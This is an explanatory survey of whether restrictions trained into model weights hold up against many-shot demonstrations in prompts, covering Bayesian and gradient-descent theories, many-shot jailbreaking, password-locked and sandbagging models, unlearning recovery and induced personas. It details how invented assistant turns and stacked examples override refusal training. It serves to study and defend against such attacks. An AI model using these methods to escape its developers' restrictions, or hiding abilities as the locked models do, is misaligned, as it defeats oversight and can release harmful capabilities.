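# Whether Usage Restrictions Built into Model Weights Survive Users' In-Context Demonstrations

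## What a weight-level restriction is and what users can put in a prompt

Most large language models can do far more than any one deployment calls for, so developers try to limit them. A company may want its customer-service model to stick to customer service, and an AI laboratory may want a general-purpose model to withhold help with weapons. A weight-level restriction is a limit that the developer trains into the model's weights, so it remains part of the model wherever the model is used. Users can try to get around it by filling the prompt with examples of the behaviour the developer tried to rule out, since language models are good at picking up patterns from examples. Whether the restriction holds depends a good deal on how the developer built it and on what the examples contain.

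### Weights, prompts and learning from examples

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. During training, the developer runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The long first stage, called pretraining, uses an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of chosen examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and every user gets the same ones.

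The prompt differs from user to user. The model's context window limits its length. This window is the most text the model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). At the start of 2023, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), it held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of one million tokens for that model, one of the strongest now on sale. That is about 2,500 pages, based on the figure of about 500 pages for 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

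A prompt can include worked examples of a task, called demonstrations or shots. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) defines in-context learning as learning a task from a few demonstrations. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, unlike the older few-shot methods with which the survey contrasts it. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the standard example, in which a prompt listing English words with their French translations leads the model to translate the next English word.

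Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model to answer questions about bills and decline everything else. A user pastes in fifty demonstrations, each a request for a poem followed by a poem presented as the model's own, and then asks for one more. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained similar models in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, motivated by shopping bots that give out coding advice. Each model was trained to handle one kind of task, such as judging the sentiment of a review, and to answer all other requests with a fixed sentence of refusal.

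The company could instead leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. One has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and the other is for organisations that apply for access. If "same underlying model" means the same weights, the difference between the products must come from outside the model, so it is not a weight-level restriction.

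### Four kinds of restriction, and what each leaves behind

Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline certain requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define restricted behaviours as those that a safety-trained model has been trained to avoid. The definition doesn't depend on harm, so writing a poem counts if the developer trained the model not to write poems. The ability to write one stays in the weights. Wei and colleagues point out that pretraining is far broader than safety training, and that a common recipe for safety training penalises the model for drifting far from its original predictions. Yunis and colleagues compared the internal representation of each token before and after training and found that ordinary fine-tuning had altered only the representations at the tail end of the prompt, so most of the model's processing of a forbidden request apparently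 runs as it did before.

An access lock makes an ability appear only when the prompt contains a password, a credential or a permitted topic. The billing model has an access lock whose key is the topic. Its training looks much like refusal training, except that it specifies what to allow rather than what to decline. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built locks that work without any refusal. They fine-tuned a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker model's answers when it doesn't. Without the password, a user sees only bad work, although by construction the model still has all of the strong ability.

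Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a finished model. The company might use it to try to remove verse altogether. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) formalises the ideal result as a model that behaves as if its developer had retrained it from scratch without the unwanted data. Actual methods fall short of this. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text tends to bring the forgotten content back, which ideally would not happen with a retrained model, so something must have stayed in the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that unlearning shifts the model's focus away from certain key words tied to the knowledge but leaves much of the knowledge in place.

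Circuit breaking, a closely related method, trains the model so that restricted content produces activations at right angles to the original ones, while activations on ordinary content stay the same. The aim is to disrupt the model's internal processing of restricted content.

Data exclusion removes the material from the training data before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after discarding documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. Their stricter filter cut 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Such a model still learns everything else, including general vocabulary, neighbouring science, and how to read a passage and reason from it.

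### Signalling, cueing and supplying

The fifty poems can affect the model in more than one way. They may simply indicate that the conversation calls for poems, bring out something the model still holds but does not readily produce, or supply information that the weights lack.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured signalling and teaching separately. They gave models demonstrations from 16 classification datasets, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. In one condition they assigned the labels at random, so the demonstrations showed the kind of task but nothing about which answers were right. With eight such examples, even a model of 350 million parameters beat chance by about ten points, and neither larger models nor more examples helped much. In another condition they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model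 had to work out the mapping from the examples. Small models did this badly, but large ones improved steadily with more examples, and with 16 examples two of the largest matched their results on normal labels.

If signalling a task takes only a handful of examples, the billing model should drop its restriction after a few poems or not at all. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Pan and colleagues tested models that had not been fine-tuned against the task. A signal may need many repetitions to outweigh such fine-tuning, as a Bayesian account of in-context learning would predict. How demonstrations work on safety-trained models is still under study. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) treats as a central question whether they work through their pairing of inputs with answers, their surface format or the task they imply.

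Cueing matters most for unlearned models. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning* reports a test in which researchers could change only the prompt. They recovered roughly twice as much "forgotten" knowledge by emphasizing words related to it as by randomly sampling the model's answers.

Signalling and cueing are both forms of recovery, since they bring out an ability the weights still hold. In supply, the prompt itself provides the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they don't count a prompt as reasonable if it effectively provides the capability. In their example, a prompt may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

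Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that users can restore removed knowledge through the prompt, even when the removal was perfect. If a developer erases the concept of a tiger, the model still knows what a cat is and still needs "big" and "striped" to deal with zebras. A user can then write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. This also works on a model that has never seen a tiger, which is the best result any unlearning method can achieve. The paper uses constructed cases and reports no measurements, but O'Brien and colleagues found the same effect in practice. Their filtered models did well on restricted questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

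A restriction can therefore survive one kind of prompt and fail against another. Refusal training and locks leave the restricted knowledge in the model, so a convincing signal in the prompt could be enough to release it. Data exclusion withstands such signals because the model never learned the facts, but a user can supply them in the prompt. Circuit breaking makes the methods hard to rank, because in the same experiments the circuit-broken models had trouble using the restricted passage even when the answer was in the prompt.

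One set of demonstrations may serve several of these purposes at once. A model trained without any verse could probably learn the form of a poem from fifty examples, since it already knows the words, but it could not learn the text of a particular sonnet that isn't among them. Restrictions on a style or habit are therefore more vulnerable to demonstrations than restrictions on facts.

### What the user controls

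The user controls only text. Wei and colleagues state a strict version of this threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do). Their attacker works through a chat interface, cannot see the weights or training data, and cannot change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the record of earlier messages. The attacker can try again after seeing a response. Yunis and colleagues likewise let their simulated users edit only the text of the instruction.

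Whether the user can write turns in the assistant's name matters especially for demonstrations. Special markers divide a chat model's input into roles, normally system, user and assistant. Ackerman and Panickssery explain that in training, text in the assistant's role usually shows the model following instructions within its limits, whereas text in the user's role may contain anything. Fifty poems in the assistant's role therefore appear to be the model's own earlier output, while the same poems inside a user's message are only text the user typed.

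*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) made long runs of such demonstrations widely known. It notes that the plain form of the attack requires programming access (an API), because consumer chat sites do not let people insert invented turns. A company that hosts a model can also strip role markers from users' input. Users can still type out an imitation dialogue with made-up labels, so stripping the markers changes the form of the demonstrations but does not keep them out.

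An attacker who can fine-tune a model is far stronger than one who can only write prompts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards added after pretraining. Their filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of a locked ability on tasks with long answers. Such results show what the weights still contain, but not whether the same demonstration would work in a prompt, which has to work without changing the weights.

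### How to measure a failure

The most direct measure is how often, over many requests, the model does what its training was meant to prevent. Researchers have to decide which responses count as forbidden answers. Wei and colleagues sorted responses by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and did not score the quality of the answers. Yunis and colleagues used a program that looks for words such as "cannot" or "sorry" in the first thirty characters. Its results agreed well with human judgement on their samples, but it would count a poem that began "I cannot forget" as a refusal.

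Rates are blunt when failures are rare. If the chance of a forbidden answer rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, a tester who samples twenty answers will probably see none either time. Anil and colleagues therefore also use the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. They pick a forbidden answer $a^*$ to a request $q^*$, put $n$ demonstrations in front of the request, and read off the probability that the model gives to that answer:

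$$\text{NLL} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many choices of request and demonstrations. A lower NLL means the answer is more likely. In the example just given, NLL falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a change that sampled answers would miss. But NLL measures the probability of one particular wording, and even a model that readily writes poems gives any specific poem a tiny probability. NLL is therefore better at showing the direction of change than at showing whether the model has failed.

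Plotted against the number of demonstrations, NLL often follows a power law:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $C$ sets where the curve starts (its intercept on logarithmic axes), the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is its floor. Anil and colleagues argue that training which raises the intercept merely delays failure, and that only an exponent near zero would prevent it. The length of the delay also depends on the exponent. If $K$ is zero, doubling $C$ multiplies the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given NLL by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and about 1,000 when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

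Missing knowledge is usually measured by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The WMDP benchmark tests knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Scores somewhat above that are hard to interpret, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

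### What "survive" could mean

Strictly, a restriction survives if no number of demonstrations makes the model violate it. Nobody can observe this because every test stops at some number of demonstrations, so the claim has to rest on a violation rate that stays flat as demonstrations are added, or on an argument about how the model works.

In a weaker sense, a restriction survives if the demonstrations needed to break it would not fit in the context window. Ackerman and Panickssery trained an 8-billion-parameter model to resist demonstrations and projected, from the slope of its curve on one dataset, that it would start to fail at around 256 of them. That many would take about 32,000 tokens, roughly four times the model's context window. If the projection is right, the window protects that model, but it would not protect a model with the same curve and a million-token window. Anthropic calls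 limiting the window the simplest way to prevent such attacks entirely, but prefers not to because users want long inputs.

In the third, economic sense, a restriction holds if beating it takes more money or effort than the result is worth. The prompt itself is cheap. At Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens, a full window costs $8, and a prompt of 70,000 tokens, about the longest that Anil and colleagues used to request harmful content, costs 56 cents. Finding the demonstrations can be harder. Someone who lacks the dangerous knowledge they want cannot write examples that contain it, and someone who can paste in the missing facts already has them. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about models with search tools, which add little if the user could have run the search. The billing model has an easier standard to meet, because its restriction only has to be more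 trouble to beat than getting a free poem from another chatbot.

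## Theory: how demonstrations can outweigh fine-tuning

If fifty poems in a prompt can undo the billing model's training, a theory should predict whether five would be enough, and whether stronger training could have raised the number to five thousand. The best-developed theory treats the model's response to demonstrations as Bayesian updating. Fine-tuning sets the prior probability of a forbidden task, and each demonstration then shifts the odds.

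### The Bayesian law

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for how the probability of an answer changes with the number of demonstrations. The formula assumes that a model has learned a set of tasks $T_1, \ldots, T_M$. Two tasks, writing the requested poem and declining, are enough for the billing model. Each task has a prior $\rho_m$, its share of the weight before the prompt contains any demonstrations, and the priors add up to one. Each task also gives every possible demonstration $x$ a likelihood $p(x \mid T_m)$, the probability of seeing $x$ if the task is $T_m$.

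After a series $D$ of $n$ demonstrations, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, which is the updated weight of each task:

$$p(T_m \mid D) = \frac{\rho_m \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid T_m)}{\sum_{j} \rho_j \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid T_j)}$$

The prediction for the next answer is the average of what the tasks predict, weighted by these posteriors. To get a usable curve, Arora and colleagues treat all the demonstrations as identical, so that the products become powers. Let $P^+$ be the probability of a demonstration under the demonstrated task, $P^-$ its probability under the alternative, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ the two priors. Then

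$$p(\text{next}) = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

The efficiency coefficient $K$ is the number of Bayesian updates each demonstration counts as, which can differ from one because real demonstrations are many tokens long and may be more or less informative. With $K = 0.1$, ten demonstrations count as one update. The researchers choose $K$, the priors and the likelihoods to fit the measured curve, rather than measuring them from the model's internals.

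The same law is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p(T^+ \mid D)}{p(T^- \mid D)} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

Suppose that $K = 1$, each demonstration is twice as likely under "comply" as under "refuse", and fine-tuning has lowered the prior for "comply" to 1 in 1,000. The odds of "comply" start at 1 to 999 and double with each demonstration. The posterior for "comply" is 3% after five demonstrations, 51% after ten (since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$), and 97% after fifteen. A tester who stopped at five demonstrations would think the restriction was holding well.

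If the company trains much harder and gets the prior down to 1 in 1,000,000, reaching even odds takes about 20 demonstrations, since $2^{20}$ is a little over a million. The user needs ten more poems after training makes the forbidden task a thousand times less likely. Halving $K$ would double the number of demonstrations needed in both cases. If the likelihood ratio were exactly one, no number of demonstrations would be enough, because one raised to any power is still one.

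### Suppressing a task in small transformers

Nobody knows the true priors of a commercial model, so Arora and colleagues began with models whose training data they controlled. Five hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that emit symbols according to an unseen state, each generated a fifth of the data and represented one task. The researchers trained transformers of 8 to 114 million parameters on this mixture, with about the same amount of computation for each. They used runs of three to ten symbols from one process as demonstrations and measured success by the probability the transformer assigned to the correct last symbol. Models with one or two layers showed no in-context learning, so the results come from models with 3 to 16 layers.

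The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should have been, and $K$ rose with the length of the demonstrations. Both results suggest that the parameters represent what their names imply, at least in this setting. The researchers also fitted the power law, a variant of it that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve. The errors below are percentages of the average measured probability.

| Law | Whole curve, before fine-tuning | Rest of the curve, predicted from its first 5% | Whole curve, after SFT | Whole curve, after DPO |
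|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 6.8% | 8.3% |

The Bayesian law is better than its rivals at predicting the rest of a curve from a few early points, which would help a developer foresee a failure. It is no better at describing a curve that researchers have already measured. With only the first 10% of the curve to work from, however, the ordinary power law made better predictions for the three largest models. The Bayesian law's success also depended on a simplification that makes some of its parameters share a value. Without that simplification, it had the highest extrapolation error of all the laws, at 18%.

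To imitate a restriction, the researchers then suppressed four of the five tasks. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they continued training only on data from the fifth, favoured task. The amount of data ranged from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining data. Small amounts of fine-tuning mainly changed the prior. Past a threshold, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured task, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach that threshold.

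With enough SFT, however, the models' knowledge of the suppressed tasks changed too. The probability that the fitted law assigned to correct symbols under those tasks fell after about the same amount of SFT in models of every size. Demonstrations can then restore less, because SFT has damaged the models' knowledge of the task as well as making the task less likely. Giving every model the same number of training steps, instead of the same computation, exaggerated the effect of size. Knowledge seemed to change much faster in small models, mostly because they had not finished learning in the first place.

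Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. It affected knowledge of all five tasks, including the favoured one, which also became less probable. All four laws fitted worse as DPO went on. The idea that training only resets the prior therefore works best for light SFT and becomes less accurate as training gets heavier or more contrastive.

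### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues next tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The prompts covered two reasoning benchmarks, three sets of questions with answers that expressed an unpleasant personality trait, and a set of harmful requests with compliant answers. For the harmful requests, they measured only the probability of a fixed compliant opening. This indicates how likely a model is to start complying, but gives little information about the quality of any answer that might follow.

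The four laws had average errors between 16.0% and 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the harmful requests, the Bayesian law's error ranged from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 121% for Gemma 2B, and the other laws did about as badly. These errors are too large for the laws to predict how many demonstrations a given model will withstand.

The most relevant comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B Base, which was only pretrained, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which also had instruction and safety training. According to the fitted law, Instruct had lower priors for the harmful requests and for all three personality traits, but with enough demonstrations its posteriors still rose to their ceiling. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning changes only the prior, not task knowledge.

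The paper's appendix shows that all the fitted quantities changed between Base and Instruct, not just the prior, which makes the claim hard to accept as stated. On the harmful requests, the fitted probability of a demonstrated answer under its own task fell from 0.85 in Base to 0.39 in Instruct, while $K$ rose from 0.015 to 0.035. On the personality questions, that probability rose from around 0.6 to nearly 1, and $K$ fell by more than half. It seems safe to conclude only that the tuning lowered the prior and left enough of the rest intact for demonstrations to work.

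At these low values of $K$, the worked example understates how many demonstrations are needed. With $K$ at 0.035 and the other assumptions unchanged, overcoming a prior of 1 in 1,000 takes about 280 demonstrations rather than ten.

Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, since laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct support. It found that models shown sequences of flips from biased coins often started with skewed priors but then updated roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. Evidence in the prompt also outweighed explicit instructions about the bias, which suggests that restrictions that depend on telling the model what to expect may be weak.

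### Can demonstrations overcome any finite suppression?

The law suggests a general argument that enough demonstrations will always overcome suppression by fine-tuning. Training can make a forbidden task very unlikely, but each demonstration multiplies the odds that the model will perform it. The argument has four premises, any of which can be false.

One condition is that the task keeps some prior weight. In a narrow sense it always does, because language models give every possible token a probability above zero, but a tiny chance of one forbidden sentence does not mean the model could carry on with a coherent task once the prompt has made it likely. Heavy SFT in the toy models eroded the tasks themselves, and a model that never learned a set of facts has no task of stating them correctly that demonstrations could make more likely.

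The demonstrations must also stay informative as they accumulate. If each one added only half as much to the log odds as the one before, their total contribution could never exceed twice the first, and no number of demonstrations could overcome a low enough prior.

Third, the model has to treat the user's examples as evidence about what it should do. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that the user's role may contain anything. If so, fifty poems are about equally likely to appear in a user's message whether the model then refuses or writes a fifty-first. The likelihood ratio is close to one, so the poems provide almost no evidence. Poems in the assistant's role do provide evidence, because a model that always refuses would not have written them.

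The last premise is that the context window has room for enough demonstrations. If evidence builds up as the law describes, limited window size is the weakest of the four protections, because the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the suppression, while windows have grown about 250-fold since the start of 2023.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn a version of this argument into a theorem. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good) and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component:

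$$\mathbb{P} = w\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-w)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The theorem rests on three assumptions. The weight $w$ of the ill-behaved component is above zero. The average score of that component is at or below some negative number $\gamma$, whatever prompt comes first. And the components stay distinguishable: in text drawn from $\mathbb{P}_-$, the log-probability of each further sentence is higher under $\mathbb{P}_-$ than under $\mathbb{P}_+$ by more than $\beta$ on average. For any small $\varepsilon$, there is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, with a length of

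$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)\ \text{sentences}$$

In the proof, the prompt consists of text from the ill-behaved component. Each sentence multiplies that component's relative weight by about $e^{\beta}$, until the mixture behaves almost exactly like $\mathbb{P}_-$. If one demonstration counts as one sentence, the worked example corresponds to $\beta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With $w$ at one in a million and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the formula gives about 25 sentences, compared with 20 to reach even odds.

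Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show the opposite of agreeableness. They then fed its output to the original. A fit to the early part of the curve put the crossover at about three sentences, and the chat model did start to misbehave at about that length. They also estimated that $\beta$ was five times larger for the chat model than for the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so each sentence of it has a larger effect. If that is right, the higher $\beta$ offsets some of what the company gains from a lower $w$.

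In a real conversation, the text also includes the model's replies. Wolf and colleagues show that early refusals add weight to the well-behaved component, so the user has to write more to overcome them. This helps explain why invented assistant turns are so useful to an attacker, since they put compliance where the refusals would have been. A fixed system prompt that encourages good behaviour also makes the attack harder, but the attack's length needs to grow only in proportion to the prompt's.

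Wolf and colleagues point out that a defence could remove the ill-behaved component altogether, so that $w$ is zero, or keep prompts too short for the attack to work. A more interesting defence would target the assumption that some component stays ill-behaved after every prompt and is clearly recognisable in the text. The theorem does not apply to a model that goes back to refusing however many bad examples come before, because it has no such component. Training models to discount demonstrations aims to produce such a model. The paper's broader conclusion, that an adversarial prompt can reverse any realistic alignment process, therefore goes further than the theorem. Only tests on a given model can settle whether it satisfies the assumptions.

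### Belief dynamics and the persona experiment

In Arora and colleagues' law every demonstration carries the same weight. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let the evidence build up more slowly. Their model also covers activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards or away from a trait. With $N$ demonstrations and steering of strength $m$, the log odds of the demonstrated behaviour are

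$$\ln(\text{odds}) = b + a\,m + g\,N^{1-s}$$

Here $b$ is the log of the prior odds, $a$ and $g$ set the strength of steering and of evidence, and $s$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later demonstrations lose in value. Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover point, where the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{g}\right)^{1/(1-s)}$$

The discount makes suppression more effective for the developer. Lowering the prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 doubles the size of $b$. With no discount, that doubles the number of demonstrations needed, as in the worked example, but with $s = 0.5$ it quadruples the number. The number is still finite for any $s$ below one.

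Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no personality questions and up to 128 demonstrations. They fitted it at some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at others. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. Steering simply moved the curve left or right, as a change in the prior would. These are strong results for a formula with four fitted parameters, but they concern average behaviour, choices between two options, and mostly models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as phi-4-mini.

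Fine-tuning differs from steering, but *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for fine-tuning to the same log odds. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler as questions and answers, none of which identified him by itself, and then asked the model for its name, birthplace, parents' names and year of birth. With about six facts, half of the answers matched Hitler, and with fifteen nearly all of them did. The share of matching answers followed the S-shaped curve that the belief-dynamics model predicts.

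The effect spread well beyond biography. On five unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, a score for how well its answers fitted a safe assistant fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell from 91 to 74. Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 of them. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the prompt can only call up a persona that pretraining has already made coherent, which restates the requirement of a nonzero prior. In a follow-up with 15 historical figures, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that facts from other people's lives had a significantly smaller effect than facts about the figure, on a measure tied to the beliefs of the figure's era.

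Berczi and colleagues also tested demonstrations against fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts until it took on the persona, then filled the prompt with answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant. These examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment score after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. Unlike in the usual attack, the fine-tuning instilled the bad behaviour here, but the same arithmetic should apply, and more training did make the result much harder to undo. The experiment doesn't show why. The prior may have moved too far for the number of examples used, in which case a longer prompt would eventually have worked, or the examples may have stopped having much effect, in which case it might never have.

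In a further test resembling an access lock, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to show the persona only if a tag was present. Counterexamples with the tag lowered the rate of persona answers in tagged prompts from 60% to zero, while counterexamples without the tag raised it to 72%. Demonstrations apparently count as evidence only for the condition they appear under, so their total number can be a poor guide to their effect on a lock.

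The prompts may not have changed the model's persona in any deep sense. A reader who put the facts into a single user message found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes commented on the profile instead of adopting it. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that persona induction through prompts is "largely role-play". The difference between role-play and a deeper change may not matter much for a usage restriction, because a forbidden answer breaks the restriction even when the model gives it in character. But it matters for the theory, because the model may be following the examples as an implied instruction.

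### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

A rival account explains the effect without priors or evidence. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) observed that attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, can be written in a form that resembles gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. They proposed that demonstrations act as temporary fine-tuning. On this view, the fifty poems in effect retrain the billing model for one reply, and the model follows them if their effect is stronger than that of the company's fine-tuning.

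Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make part of this exact. In a simplified transformer block, let $A$ be the output of attention for the current token without the demonstrations, $\delta A$ the change that the demonstrations cause, and $W$ the weight matrix that acts on the result. Removing the demonstrations and adding

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A^{\top}}{\lVert A \rVert^2}$$

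to the weights gives the same output. To check it, multiply $W + \Delta W$ by $A$: the result is $WA + W\,\delta A$, which is what the block computes when the demonstrations are present. The model never actually performs this update.

The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model, so it can't by itself predict whether demonstrations will defeat a restriction. Dherin and colleagues obtain true gradient descent on the demonstrated examples only in a simplified model with linear attention and specially chosen weights. They also note that any series of additive updates can be written as gradient descent, so that form alone shows little. A later extension, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

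Critics have also pointed to the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference, but *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) found that LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when the same eight demonstrations were reordered. This objection is weaker against versions of the gradient-descent theory that update after each example. The objection also applies to the Bayesian law, which counts demonstrations and ignores their order. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) examined a more literal version of the idea, in which a large transformer trains a smaller one inside itself, and found no indication that real models do this.

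Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, apply the implicit fine-tuning view to safety training. They tracked the internal representation of a fixed harmful request in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B while adding harmful demonstrations. With one demonstration, it lay among the representations of harmful requests, and by sixteen it had gradually moved to those of harmless ones. The measurements are consistent with either gradual retraining or a gradual build-up of evidence. The paper's derivation to explain them is an approximation that assumes small changes. It also averages over the demonstrations, so it gives the drift a direction but doesn't explain why sixteen similar examples should move the representation further than one.

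Chen and colleagues' defence is harder to explain by simply counting evidence. Adding one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request substantially reduced the success of many-shot attacks on several models. If all demonstrations were equally informative, one refusal would cancel only one compliant answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model respond unusually strongly to an explicit refusal. The example's position at the end of the prompt may also matter, but neither the Bayesian law nor the belief-dynamics model has a term for position.

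## Experiments with models locked to a task or a password

Theory predicts when demonstrations should overcome fine-tuning, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction on a commercial model because they don't know how well it would perform without its restriction. Researchers therefore install their own restrictions on mostly harmless abilities, such as writing code or answering exam questions. Because they know how well the model performed before the restriction, they can measure how much of that performance a prompt restores.

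### How to build a password lock

Greenblatt and colleagues start with a set of problems and collect two answers to each. Let $S(x)$ be a strong model's answer to problem $x$, $W(x)$ a weak model's answer, and $p$ the password. The training data are

$$D = \{(x,\ W(x))\} \cup \{(p + x + p,\ S(x))\}$$

where the plus signs join pieces of text. Ordinary fine-tuning on $D$ installs the lock. For the coding task, the locked model began as a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and learned to imitate a model with 1 billion. The password was an unremarkable English sentence. In 80% of the examples that called for a weak answer, the researchers inserted a wrong password, so the model had to learn that particular sentence and could not simply react to any stray text.

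A lock of this kind gives researchers a floor and a ceiling. They can then express any attempt to open it as a share of the gap:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after the attempt} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with the password} - \text{locked score}}$$

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 35% after an attempt to unlock it, the attempt has recovered half of the hidden ability.

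Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made a harder version of the password-locked model for *The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of ways to bring out hidden abilities. They added circuit breaking to the password lock to scramble the model's internal activations when the password is missing. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, built such a model and found that the ability was still there, since with the password its accuracy was within four points of the original model's. When they removed the small set of added weights that did the scrambling, the model went back to being an ordinary password-locked one.

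### Demonstrations in the prompt compared with fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues' well-known result is that fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often unlocks a model. Their evidence on prompting comes from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Every MMLU prompt they used in training included one correctly solved question, so the model learned to disregard one good demonstration and answer badly. They conclude from this task that prompting with examples is sometimes not enough, whereas fine-tuning on a few hundred solved questions recovered most of the ability. By the Bayesian law, one demonstration should seldom have much effect anyway, and the result does not show what effect fifty would have.

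The difference between one example and several hundred probably comes from how much information the answers contain. A full program shows the model a great deal about how to respond, while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which shows it little and is easy to memorise. The same may be true of demonstrations in a prompt, but the experiment did not test this.

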